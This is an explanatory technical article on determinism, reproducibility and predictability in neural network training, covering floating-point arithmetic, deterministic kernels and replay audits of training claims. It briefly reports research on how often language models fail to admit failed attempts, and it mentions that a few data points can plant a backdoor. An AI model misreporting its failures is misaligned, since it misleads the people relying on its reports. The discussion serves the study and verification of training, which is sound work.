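# Determinism and unpredictability in neural network training

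## Determinism, reproducibility and predictability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest language models have more than a trillion of them. Training sets these weights so that the network can classify images, play games or write text. A computer does this by repeating one small calculation many thousands of times. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, so an engineer can in principle repeat the whole process and get exactly the same weights. In practice, two runs of the same training often produce models that behave differently, and engineers cannot predict much of the result beforehand. These facts are compatible because determinism, reproducibility and predictability are separate properties.

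### Training as a repeated step

The calculation starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, then takes fresh examples and does the same again. Going through all the data at every step would cost too much, so each step uses a small sample, a batch. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the step as

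θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Pₜ ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after step t, Bₜ for the batch, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the step length. Pₜ is a correction that some optimizers compute from earlier gradients.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)², so the gradient is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6 and the second to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. Real training applies the same update rule to billions of weights at once, on a loss with too many dimensions to draw.

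Developers train language models in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a huge body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, reports using more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One form, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers more likely.

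A recipe is everything the developer chooses for training (architecture, data, objective, optimizer and settings). A run is one execution of a recipe and ends in one set of weights. A checkpoint is the state of a model saved at some point during a run.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, compress a whole run into one expression. If F is a single training step and the run has N steps, the final weights are

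θ_N = F(… F(F(θ₀; ξ₁); ξ₂) …; ξ_N)

The symbols ξ₁ to ξ_N represent all the randomness in each training step: which examples are in the batch, any random changes to those examples, and any variation in how the hardware does its arithmetic. Once these are fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights θ₀.

### What a seed fixes

Most of the list comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for a given starting number, called the seed. In the fine-tuning experiments in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), the seed sets which examples a run draws from a larger pool, the order in which it sees them, the initial values of newly added weights, and the pattern of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. The seed's value is arbitrary. Choi and colleagues examined the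 documentation of about 200 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that 56% listed a fixed seed. In 84% of those cases the seed was 42, usually because the training software sets it by default.

Publishing the seed is of limited help, since the same seed gives a different model on other hardware or library versions. The random number generators may also differ. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) raises the question of whether two implementations of a generator produce the same numbers when restored to the same internal state. It also gives a hypothetical example of a researcher whose runs mostly reach 91% to 94% accuracy, but one reaches only 74%. The paper argues that the cause must lie in the random elements of training, because computers are deterministic.

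Fixing the random seed may not make training reproducible. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for managing an investment portfolio, repeated one configuration with the same seed on the same device. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, but the excess return on test data ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%, which is 70% of the range across a hundred different seeds. The seed did not fix the order in which the graphics chip carried out its arithmetic, and a different order gives slightly different rounding errors. When the software fixes that order too, the runs repeat but are somewhat slower.

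### Three definitions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the world is deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes what happens afterward. Similarly, training is deterministic if the same complete starting state always leads to the same result.

In a deterministic system, a description of the present state fixes what happens next only if it is complete. The encyclopedia entry points out that the state of the solar system a month ago does not fix what a stargazer sees tonight, because starlight has come in from outside since then. It also cites an argument by the philosopher Jenann Ismael that any such description needs the clause "and nothing else" to rule out interference from omitted factors. Saved weights are a similarly incomplete description of a training run. To fix how training continues, engineers also need the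 optimizer's running averages, the position in the data, the state of the random number generators, and the execution configuration, meaning the low-level way the machine does the arithmetic (which chips it uses, how it splits the batch, and in what order it adds). Engineers who call training "non-deterministic" usually mean that the recipe and seed leave part of this state unspecified, not that the chip's arithmetic is random.

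Reproducibility is the extent to which repeating a training run gives the same result. Training is bitwise reproducible if a repeated run gives exactly the same weights, down to the last bit. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) achieved this in a check before its main experiments, where repeated branches agreed exactly in weights, optimizer state and raw outputs. But *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), summarising the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, notes that engineers can make training repeatable on a given platform and software release but generally have no guarantee across types of chip or versions of the library.

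Behavioural reproducibility is the looser grade. A recipe meets it if separate runs produce models that behave alike in the respects that matter, even if their weights differ. Someone has to choose those respects, and a recipe can be reproducible in some but not others.

A result is predictable if people can say what it will be, to a stated accuracy, without carrying out the run. This depends on what they know and how much they can compute. People have conflated predictability with determinism since at least the early nineteenth century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism with an intellect that knows every force and position in nature and finds nothing uncertain. The philosopher Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of prediction in 1982. The encyclopedia entry argues that the two are distinct, because no finite intelligence inside the world could do the computing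 that Laplace's intellect does, and parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable. It concludes that, for humans and other finite agents, the two "are simply not logically connected at all". *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) credits Henri Poincaré as one of the first among physicists to see the mistake. Poincaré studied three bodies moving under gravity and found that an exact starting state fixes a single path, but slight uncertainty about that state can make long-range forecasts practically impossible.

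### A simple rule that defeats forecasting

A simple example is to start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on. Anyone who starts from 0.3 and rounds in the same way gets the same numbers.

Now suppose the starting value is off by one part in ten billion. Writing x as sin²(a) for some angle a turns 4x(1 − x) into 4 sin²(a) cos²(a), which equals sin²(2a). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. (The error in x grows faster at some steps and slower at others, but on average it doubles too.) After 33 steps, an error of 0.0000000001 has grown by a factor of 2³³, about 8.6 billion, to about 0.86, which is nearly the whole range of x. Knowing the starting value a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 20 steps.

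*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes this exponential growth of arbitrarily small differences as the signature of chaos. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) similarly concludes that the present can fix the future even when finite-precision information about the present is not enough to forecast it. The rule demonstrates this logical point, but it should not be taken as a model of training. In the one-weight network, a starting error shrinks by a fifth at every step, and Kwok and colleagues found that diverging runs of real networks do not move apart exponentially.

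By contrast, nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will lie between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. The chaotic rule also has a steady long-run average. From almost any starting value, a third of the numbers it produces in the long run fall below 0.25. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the classic physical example of air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature.

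Some training behaves like a coin toss. Choi and colleagues trained a detector of false answers repeatedly, changing only the seed. Most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below their threshold, several of them close to chance. They could estimate the failure rate but could not predict which seeds would fail. Unlike a coin's chance of heads, which people can infer from its symmetry, the failure rate of this recipe became known only after dozens of runs.

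### How the combinations look in training

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on arithmetic puzzles and measured its failure disclosure, the rate at which it admits that an attempted solution failed. With the seed and execution configuration fixed, all five reruns were bit-for-bit identical. Across 20 different seeds, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while failure disclosure ranged from 26% to 90%. Being able to repeat a run exactly did not help predict the result of a new seed.

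Loss is the standard example of a predictable result of training. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past runs that predict final loss from the amount of computing, the amount of data and the number of weights. These laws hold across many orders of magnitude. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a related regularity in four models with between 3.7 and 36 billion weights, all trained on the same collection of text. When each model's loss curve is divided by its final loss, the four curves nearly coincide. The division forces the curves to meet at the end, but their agreement earlier in training is real.

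| Repeats bit for bit? | Predictable beforehand? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The one-weight network: the formula w = 3 − 3 × 0.8ᵗ gives the weight after any number of steps t |
| Yes | No | Failure disclosure in Feng and colleagues: five identical reruns, yet 26% to 90% across seeds |
| No | Yes | The final loss of a large pretraining run, which the scaling laws in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* forecast although separate runs end in different weights |
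| No | No | The portfolio system in *Beyond Model Capacity*: one seed, with excess returns from −83.1% to +306.7% |

DeepSeek-V4 belongs with the second row, at a far larger scale. Its developers rewrote the low-level routines to make the arithmetic bitwise reproducible from pretraining through to use, but they still ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. They found two remedies that worked, though they call a full theoretical understanding of why an open question. Determinism helped them after a spike had occurred, because an engineer who can replay a spike exactly has a better chance of finding its numerical cause.

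One case from the K2-Horizon team does not fit neatly into any row of the table. After the loss jumped near step 199,555 of their largest run, the run restarted from a checkpoint shortly before. Six replays reached step 199,538. The loss spiked around that step in five of them, within four steps of one another, but not in the sixth. The replays were not identical, but after the first few, an engineer could have predicted the next one fairly well.

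### Two reasons for not knowing

In the chaotic rule, prediction fails because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Prediction can also fail when people know the starting state exactly but have no way to find the outcome with less computation than running the whole process. Wolfram named this computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science*. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, since a formula gives its position at any later date. Wolfram contrasts this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule about their neighbours. For some of these, there appears to be no way to find the outcome except by computing every step.

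These two kinds of ignorance can occur separately. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), a starting value of sin²(a) becomes sin²(2ⁿa) after n steps, so someone who knew the start exactly could calculate step 1,000 directly. The state of Rule 110, a cellular automaton, is a row of zeros and ones that anyone can copy without error, but the way to learn a distant row is still to compute the rows before it.

It is unsettled how general computational irreducibility is. Wolfram holds that practically every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is irreducible. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) treats this as a conjecture and seeks a formal definition of irreducibility. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) observes that Wolfram's book does not supply one. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that Wolfram seems to leave open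 whether no shortcut exists or nobody has found one. *Mastering Uncertainty* goes further and argues that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables, using the gas law as an example.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), a paper on neural networks as models of the brain, argues that there is probably no shortcut to a network's learning, and that no existing mathematical model can predict the final result without going through the training. This is hard to dispute today for the complete weights of a large network, but it is too strong as a claim about everything one might want to know, because scaling laws provide a shortcut to one number, the loss. Researchers have to test separately whether similar shortcuts exist for other quantities, such as how often a model discloses its failures.

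A weather forecaster can never measure the whole atmosphere, but a developer with a bitwise reproducible training setup has the complete starting state on disk. Any remaining surprise comes from not knowing what that state will lead to. The developer could find out by doing the full run once as a rehearsal, but this would take as much compute as the run itself.

### Variation between runs and randomness in answers

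Sampling from a trained language model introduces a different kind of randomness, which people often confuse with variation between training runs. Given some text, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. In Farid's notation, the probabilities are softmax(z/T), where z is the scores, softmax converts them to probabilities, and T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and as T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches one. The model's weights stay fixed during sampling. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) makes the same distinction from a philosophical perspective, describing a trained network with fixed weights as deterministic in theory and settings such as temperature as deliberate sources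 of randomness in its output.

Sampling randomness is variation in the answers of one fixed model, while run-to-run variation is the spread of a measured quantity across training runs of one recipe. Suppose a model admits failure in 60% of its failed attempts. A thousand such attempts are enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Another run of the same recipe could produce a model that admits failure 30% of the time. Detecting that difference requires more training runs, because further questions to the first model can't reveal it. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling randomness.

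In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own sampled answers, so the random draws that produce them join the list ξ. An unlucky draw during training can change the weights behind every later answer, whereas in a finished model it spoils only one. Feng and colleagues restored one complete saved state from halfway through training, kept the data order, and changed only the later draws. The continuations ended with widely different rates of failure disclosure.

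## How identical runs come to differ in their arithmetic

In the portfolio study, fixing the seed did not fix the order in which the chip added numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent for the scale. Bfloat16, a common choice for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and it rounds to 256 because the usual rule for ties chooses the neighbour with a zero as the last of its eight digits.

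Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1, and rounds each result to bfloat16:

(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

In the first line, rounding removes each 1. In the second, the two 1s combine first, and their sum is large enough to affect the result.

Using more digits makes the discrepancy smaller but doesn't remove it. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes out as 10⁻⁶. Chips usually keep running totals in single precision even when the inputs are in bfloat16, so most discrepancies in training are in the last few digits. One order gives the exact answer in these small examples, but in a sum of thousands of fractions nearly every order introduces some rounding error, and no order is inherently more correct than the others.

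### Where the order changes

A GPU, the graphics chip used for most training, is fast because it does many additions at once. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The chip can split one such sum among several processors and then combine their partial sums.

One way to combine partial sums is atomic addition, in which each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on tiny differences in timing, so it can change when the same machine repeats the same operation. Achanta (2026) tested this in *FoldAttention* on attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text. The nondeterministic kernels (small GPU programs, each for one operation) that compute attention's gradients gave bit-identical results when rerun on at most 8% of the input shapes.

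This race between processors does not explain all variation, though people often assume it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times and produces the same bits every time. None of the kernels that a language model needs to produce text depends on which processor finishes first, yet users who send the same question twice at temperature zero can get different answers.

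A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its software chooses how to split each sum based on the batch's shape. The arithmetic behind one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Someone who knew every request could repeat the result, but users know only their own requests.

In training, the developer controls the batch, but if it is too big for the chip's memory, the program has to process it in pieces and add their gradients together. Splitting 512 examples into eight pieces gives the same gradient as splitting them into sixteen in exact arithmetic, but a slightly different one in floating point.

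The number of chips has a similar effect. Developers often split one weight matrix across several GPUs, and in some layers each GPU holds only part of every sum. One GPU might add eight numbers, a to h, from left to right. Two GPUs would compute a + b + c + d and e + f + g + h separately, then add the results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the same competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With the random seed fixed, they still got an average of twelve different texts per problem.

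Changing the type of chip also changes the sums. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. They computed different scores for the next token from the same weights because Nvidia's software library selects a different order of addition for each GPU. Fixing the order in the language model's linear layers made the outputs of those layers match to the last bit on all three.

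Order is not the only thing that varies between chips. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, had to remove several other differences to make one training run repeatable on hardware from different makers:

- Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. With three decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 the first way and 0 the second.
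- Apple's GPUs replace the very smallest floating-point numbers with zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default.
- An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed.

The team solved the problem with the random sequences by using a generator that computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The numbers are therefore the same regardless of which chip computes them or how the work is split.

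### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for a given input is the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for attention, matrix multiplication and a step that rescales the values between layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that such kernels have one processor finish each sum alone. A larger batch then requires more sums but doesn't change the order of addition within each one.

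Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they restrict how long sums can be split, and splitting them keeps all of a GPU's processors busy when the batch is small. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a bad case in which a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. To reduce the slowdown, *Detent* (2026) allows a choice among several batch-invariant kernels, provided that the choice does not depend on the batch, and reports speeds close to those of ordinary software.

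Batch invariance does not cover a change in the number of GPUs. In the twelve-way test by Zhang and colleagues, batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different texts only from twelve to about eight. Their own solution fixes the grouping as a tree:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute half each, and four can compute a pair each, with the same additions every time. All twelve set-ups then produced the same text for each problem, but generating it took 22% to 63% longer than with the ordinary kernels.

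### Two programs, one model

Reinforcement learning is especially exposed to these effects because it normally runs the same model in two programs. A generator, built for speed, writes the answers. A trainer, built for computing gradients, then calculates the probability of each token in those answers and updates the weights. The two programs load identical weights but split their sums differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the answers are supposed to come from the model being trained, but by the trainer's calculations they come from a slightly different one.

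This difference directly affects the learning rule, because many methods weight each token by the trainer's current probability for it divided by the generator's probability when it drew the token. Before any update, this ratio should be exactly 1. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.52, the ratio is 1.04 even though the model has not been updated. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so these discrepancies can compound.

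The gap between the two programs' probabilities for a token is small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found single tokens for which it was as large as 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements, in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*. They trained a 30-billion-weight model on mathematics problems for 300 steps. For tokens of similar uncertainty, the typical mismatch between the generator and the trainer was 65% to 96% as large as the typical change from one training update. The errors did not cancel out over an answer, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, which pushes the errors in one direction.

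The unmodified run's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, collapsed from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. A run in which the generator and trainer agreed to the last bit kept improving to the end. With one run of each kind, some of this contrast could be luck. But a third run, which kept the mismatch and used a standard statistical correction, also collapsed, only 20 steps later than the unmodified run. Zhang and colleagues also saw better results without the mismatch when they trained a much smaller model on school mathematics. It solved 73% of the problems by the end, against 60% with ordinary kernels.

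Making the arithmetic of two programs almost identical can still leave most of the mismatch in their outputs. Zhu and colleagues started from two computations that matched exactly and changed one number in the first layer's input for one token by the smallest step the format allows. On the tokens that followed, the difference in probabilities rose to between 69% and 91% of the mismatch between two unmodified programs. The model they used is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a tiny change in the scores used to choose them can change which subnetworks are selected.

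The Unimatch system removes the dependence on the order of addition, rather than making the generator and trainer add in the same order. Where possible, it divides the work so that each GPU computes complete sums. Elsewhere it converts the numbers to integers before adding them, since integer addition is exact and gives the same total in any order. This guarantees only that the generator and trainer compute the same probabilities. The gradients for attention still depend on how the trainer divides long texts among its GPUs, so a whole run may not be repeatable even when the two programs agree.

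### Making a whole run repeatable

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of the chipmaker's training software, lists what an exact repeat requires. The engineer must fix the seeds, forbid kernels that use atomic addition, and fix the method by which chips add their results together. The engineer must also switch off autotuning, which times several kernels and keeps the fastest, because the fastest one may differ from one run to the next. The number of GPUs, the division of work among them and the software versions must all stay the same.

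Reinforcement learning needs these precautions in both the program that generates samples and the one that trains the model. The instructions in vLLM's *Reproducibility* combine batch-invariant generation with a deterministic mode in the trainer. The first step is to uninstall FlashAttention-3, a popular set of fast attention kernels.

Making training deterministic slows attention more than most other operations. The slowdown occurs in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, because many processors contribute to the same gradient. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode that makes them add their contributions in a fixed sequence, but processors that finish early have to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this can lower the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. They think most other operations can be made deterministic with little slowdown, because large training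 batches contain enough separate sums to occupy the chip without splitting any of them. Their method, DASH, rearranges the work so that processors reach the shared total closer to their turn, which speeds up the deterministic backward pass by up to 1.28 times.

FoldAttention produces the same total on every run without making processors wait their turn. Before adding, it computes an upper limit on the total and uses that limit to set a common unit. Each processor rounds its contribution to a whole number of units, and the chip adds these whole numbers in whatever order they arrive. With a unit of 0.01, for example, contributions of 0.333, 0.333 and 0.125 become 33, 33 and 12 (12.5 is a tie and rounds to the even number), and the total is 78 units in any order. Rounding still introduces an error, but the error no longer depends on timing.

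Achanta reports that the time for a complete training step of a one-billion-weight Llama model differed by at most 0.5% between deterministic and nondeterministic kernels. Three 2,000-step runs from scratch with the deterministic kernels ended with bit-identical weights. This is good evidence that deterministic arithmetic need not be slow at small scale. The tests used one H100, so no sums crossed between chips, and each run covered roughly 33 million tokens, about a millionth of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining data.

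The published costs look contradictory until one checks which operation each of them covers.

| What the developers hold fixed | What the figure covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition in FlashAttention-3, measured by Qiang and colleagues | Backward pass of attention only, worst case | 37.9% less throughput |
| The same mode, measured by Achanta | Backward pass of attention only | 24% more time |
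| Attention gradients in FoldAttention, from Achanta | Whole training step, one-billion-weight model | Within 0.5% |
| One agreed order for generator and trainer, from Zhu and colleagues | Whole reinforcement learning run, worst case | 91% less training throughput |
| Generator and trainer probabilities in Unimatch, from Zhu and colleagues | Whole reinforcement learning step | From 2% less time to 4% more |
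| Every operation, on chips from several makers, from Donaghy and colleagues | Whole pretraining step, six machines | About five times slower |

Only the approach in the last row lets outsiders replay single steps of the run on a home computer. To allow this, Donaghy and colleagues had to make every chip match the least capable one. Apple's GPUs discard the smallest numbers, for example, so the Nvidia chips had to discard them as well.

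### Exact repetition in practice

Developers disagree about whether to use deterministic training routinely. AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation but not for production runs. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

The DeepSeek-V4 team trains with reproducible arithmetic, and the *DeepSeek-V4* report describes the loss of speed as minimal. To do this, the team replaced Nvidia's matrix multiplication library and gave up split sums in most places. They also wrote two kernels for attention during text generation. The first assigns each text to a single processor, which is efficient until only a few texts remain and most processors are idle. The second then divides each remaining text among several processors but adds in the same order as the first, so the results match.

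In the backward pass, each processor writes its contributions to a separate area of memory, and a later step adds them together in a fixed order. The team used the same approach for one matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs, too few to occupy the chip without splitting the sums.

*DeepSeek-V4* also describes rounding some gradients up or down at random before sending them between chips. A run that does this can still be repeated exactly, but Donaghy and colleagues note that random rounding repeats only if the random number generator produces the same number at the same place each time.

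A deterministic implementation of an architecture does not make other implementations of it deterministic. AMD tested an eight-layer version of DeepSeek-V4 in its own software and found that the general determinism settings did not affect the kernels written specifically for that model. Two groups of these kernels, both in the backward pass, kept runs from repeating exactly. The configuration that did repeat exactly used so much memory that it worked only on short texts.

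Setting the random seeds is sometimes enough to make a training run repeat exactly. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas describes training a 163-million-weight language model twice, more than a month apart, on two rented machines of the same type, each with eight A100 GPUs. The code set the seeds but none of the other determinism switches. Each run processed about 3.3 billion tokens in under three and a half hours, and the two files of weights were bit-for-bit identical. Thomas had earlier found that seeds alone were not enough when fine-tuning a Qwen model as a classifier for another project.

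The portfolio runs also needed more than a seed to be reproducible. Experiences probably differ because some programs happen to call only kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, while others do not. Few developers could tell which kind they have by reading their code, but they can find out for a given set-up by running the training twice and comparing the weights.

### What still breaks an exact repeat

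Even a fully deterministic program can produce different results if the hardware is faulty. A faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error, but a healthy chip running the same step will not repeat the mistake. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses this difference to find faults. Their system records a short fingerprint of each operation's result, compares two runs that should match, and reports the first place where they differ. At ByteDance, it diagnosed more than twenty problems in production training, including silent hardware corruption and kernels with occasional race conditions. The method works only because the engineers had already removed harmless differences between runs; in an ordinary run, a mismatch in the last digit would not by itself indicate a fault.

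A changed cluster is a more common obstacle. Large runs last for weeks, machines fail, and the run may have to continue on fewer GPUs. This can change the data as well as the sums, since many data loaders divide examples according to the number of GPUs. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that assembles the same batches for any number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays the same. The order of addition still changes unless the kernels and the communication between GPUs are also independent of the number of GPUs. New chips and software updates cause the same problem, and a developer who wants to repeat a run years later may be unable to get the old chips and software.

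### One outcome among many

Deterministic kernels always add numbers in the same order, but that order is one of many reasonable ones. A different fixed order, such as the one used with eight GPUs instead of four, would be just as repeatable and could lead to different weights. In Achanta's tests, all three FoldAttention runs ended with a validation loss of 3.946, while runs with other attention kernels ended between 3.939 and 3.951.

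The same holds for the seed. Thomas could reproduce the model from seed 42 exactly, with a test loss of 3.692. Seeds 22 and 67 gave slightly better models, with losses of 3.673 and 3.654, which Thomas could not have found by repeating seed 42.

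## Re-running training to check a developer's claims

When Thomas got the same weights file from two machines, he also confirmed that the stated code, data and seed produce that model. An outside party can use the same test to check a developer's claims. For example, a company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model cannot tell from the finished weights whether the provider skipped steps to save money or added its own data. A regulator also cannot tell from the weights whether a developer followed its rules about training data.

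A verifier could check a developer's claims by repeating the whole training run, but this would take as much computation as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Practical schemes therefore repeat only parts of a run.

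### One audit from start to finish

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe an audit for outsourced fine-tuning. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a single bit of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Someone who hands over a hash is therefore committed to the file without having shown it. The audit has five steps:

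1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the starting weights, settings and dataset, and publish hashes of them.
2. During training, the provider records a hash for every step and regularly saves a checkpoint of the complete training state, not only the weights.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the record with a hash that covers all the others.
4. Only then does a public source of random numbers determine which steps the auditor will check.
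5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, confirms its hash, runs the training forward and compares the result with the record.

The steps to be checked must be chosen after the developer commits to its training record, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could do just those steps honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) and *OVIG* (2026) both use this order, and both suggest taking the random numbers for the selection from a blockchain entry that does not yet exist when the developer commits.

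Xia and colleagues tested a prototype on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a seven-billion-weight model, with checkpoints every five steps. They falsified the reported loss at step 19 and the reported update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The audit drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but the eighth, step 35, failed because the recorded update size was zero and the replay produced 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two falsehoods also caught them. The random audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, a large share because the run was so short.

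### The odds of catching a false segment

Suppose 5% of a run's segments are false and the auditor checks 20 at random. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on an honest segment, so all 20 miss with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The auditor therefore catches at least one false segment about 64% of the time. In general, if a share s of the segments is false, k checks catch at least one with probability

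1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues found that this roughly matched their measurements on small networks. The formula assumes that the auditor can draw the same segment twice. Without repeats, the chance of catching a false segment is slightly higher. If 10 of 200 segments are false, an auditor who checks ten different ones has a 40.9% chance of catching at least one, compared with 40.1% from the formula.

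| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 20 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

The formula does not depend on the length of the run. Twenty checks are as likely to catch cheating in a run of 20,000 segments as in a run of 200 if the same share of segments is false, even though they cover only a thousandth of the longer run and a tenth of the shorter one. Random checks of a large run therefore take little compute relative to the training itself, provided that the cheating is widespread.

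Spot checks are bad at catching rare cheating. If a developer falsifies one segment and trains honestly from there, every later segment replays correctly, because each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint. One falsified segment can be enough to do harm, since Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

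An auditor can sometimes find altered steps with fewer checks by focusing on steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the update, and concentrated the checks on the top 15%. When they quadrupled the learning rate at five of 200 steps, this group contained three of the five. The auditor then needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 under random selection. The method worked less well for skipped updates. In two of three runs, none of them ranked in the top group, and the auditor needed 92 checks, more than with random selection.

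### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced replay as a check on training. The method was meant to let the true owner of a stolen model show that they did the work of training it, and to check the work of untrusted computers in a shared training run. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. A verifier then replays the largest updates in each pass through the data, because a forger's shortcuts are expected to produce unusually large updates.

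The starting weights also need to be checked, since a thief could claim that the stolen model was a lucky random initialisation. Jia and colleagues test whether the starting weights look like draws from the declared random distribution. If training began from an existing model, they require a proof for that model too.

Later researchers showed that forging logs that pass this check could take less compute than honest training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. A thief gains nothing by using more compute than the original training took, but a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to. Their protocol therefore has to establish that the declared data lead to the declared weights, and that nobody could feasibly find a different dataset that leads to the same weights.

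To meet the second requirement, the random seed is computed from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in one document therefore changes the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents a developer from gradually adjusting an innocent-looking dataset until training on it produces the real model's weights, because each adjustment starts a different run.

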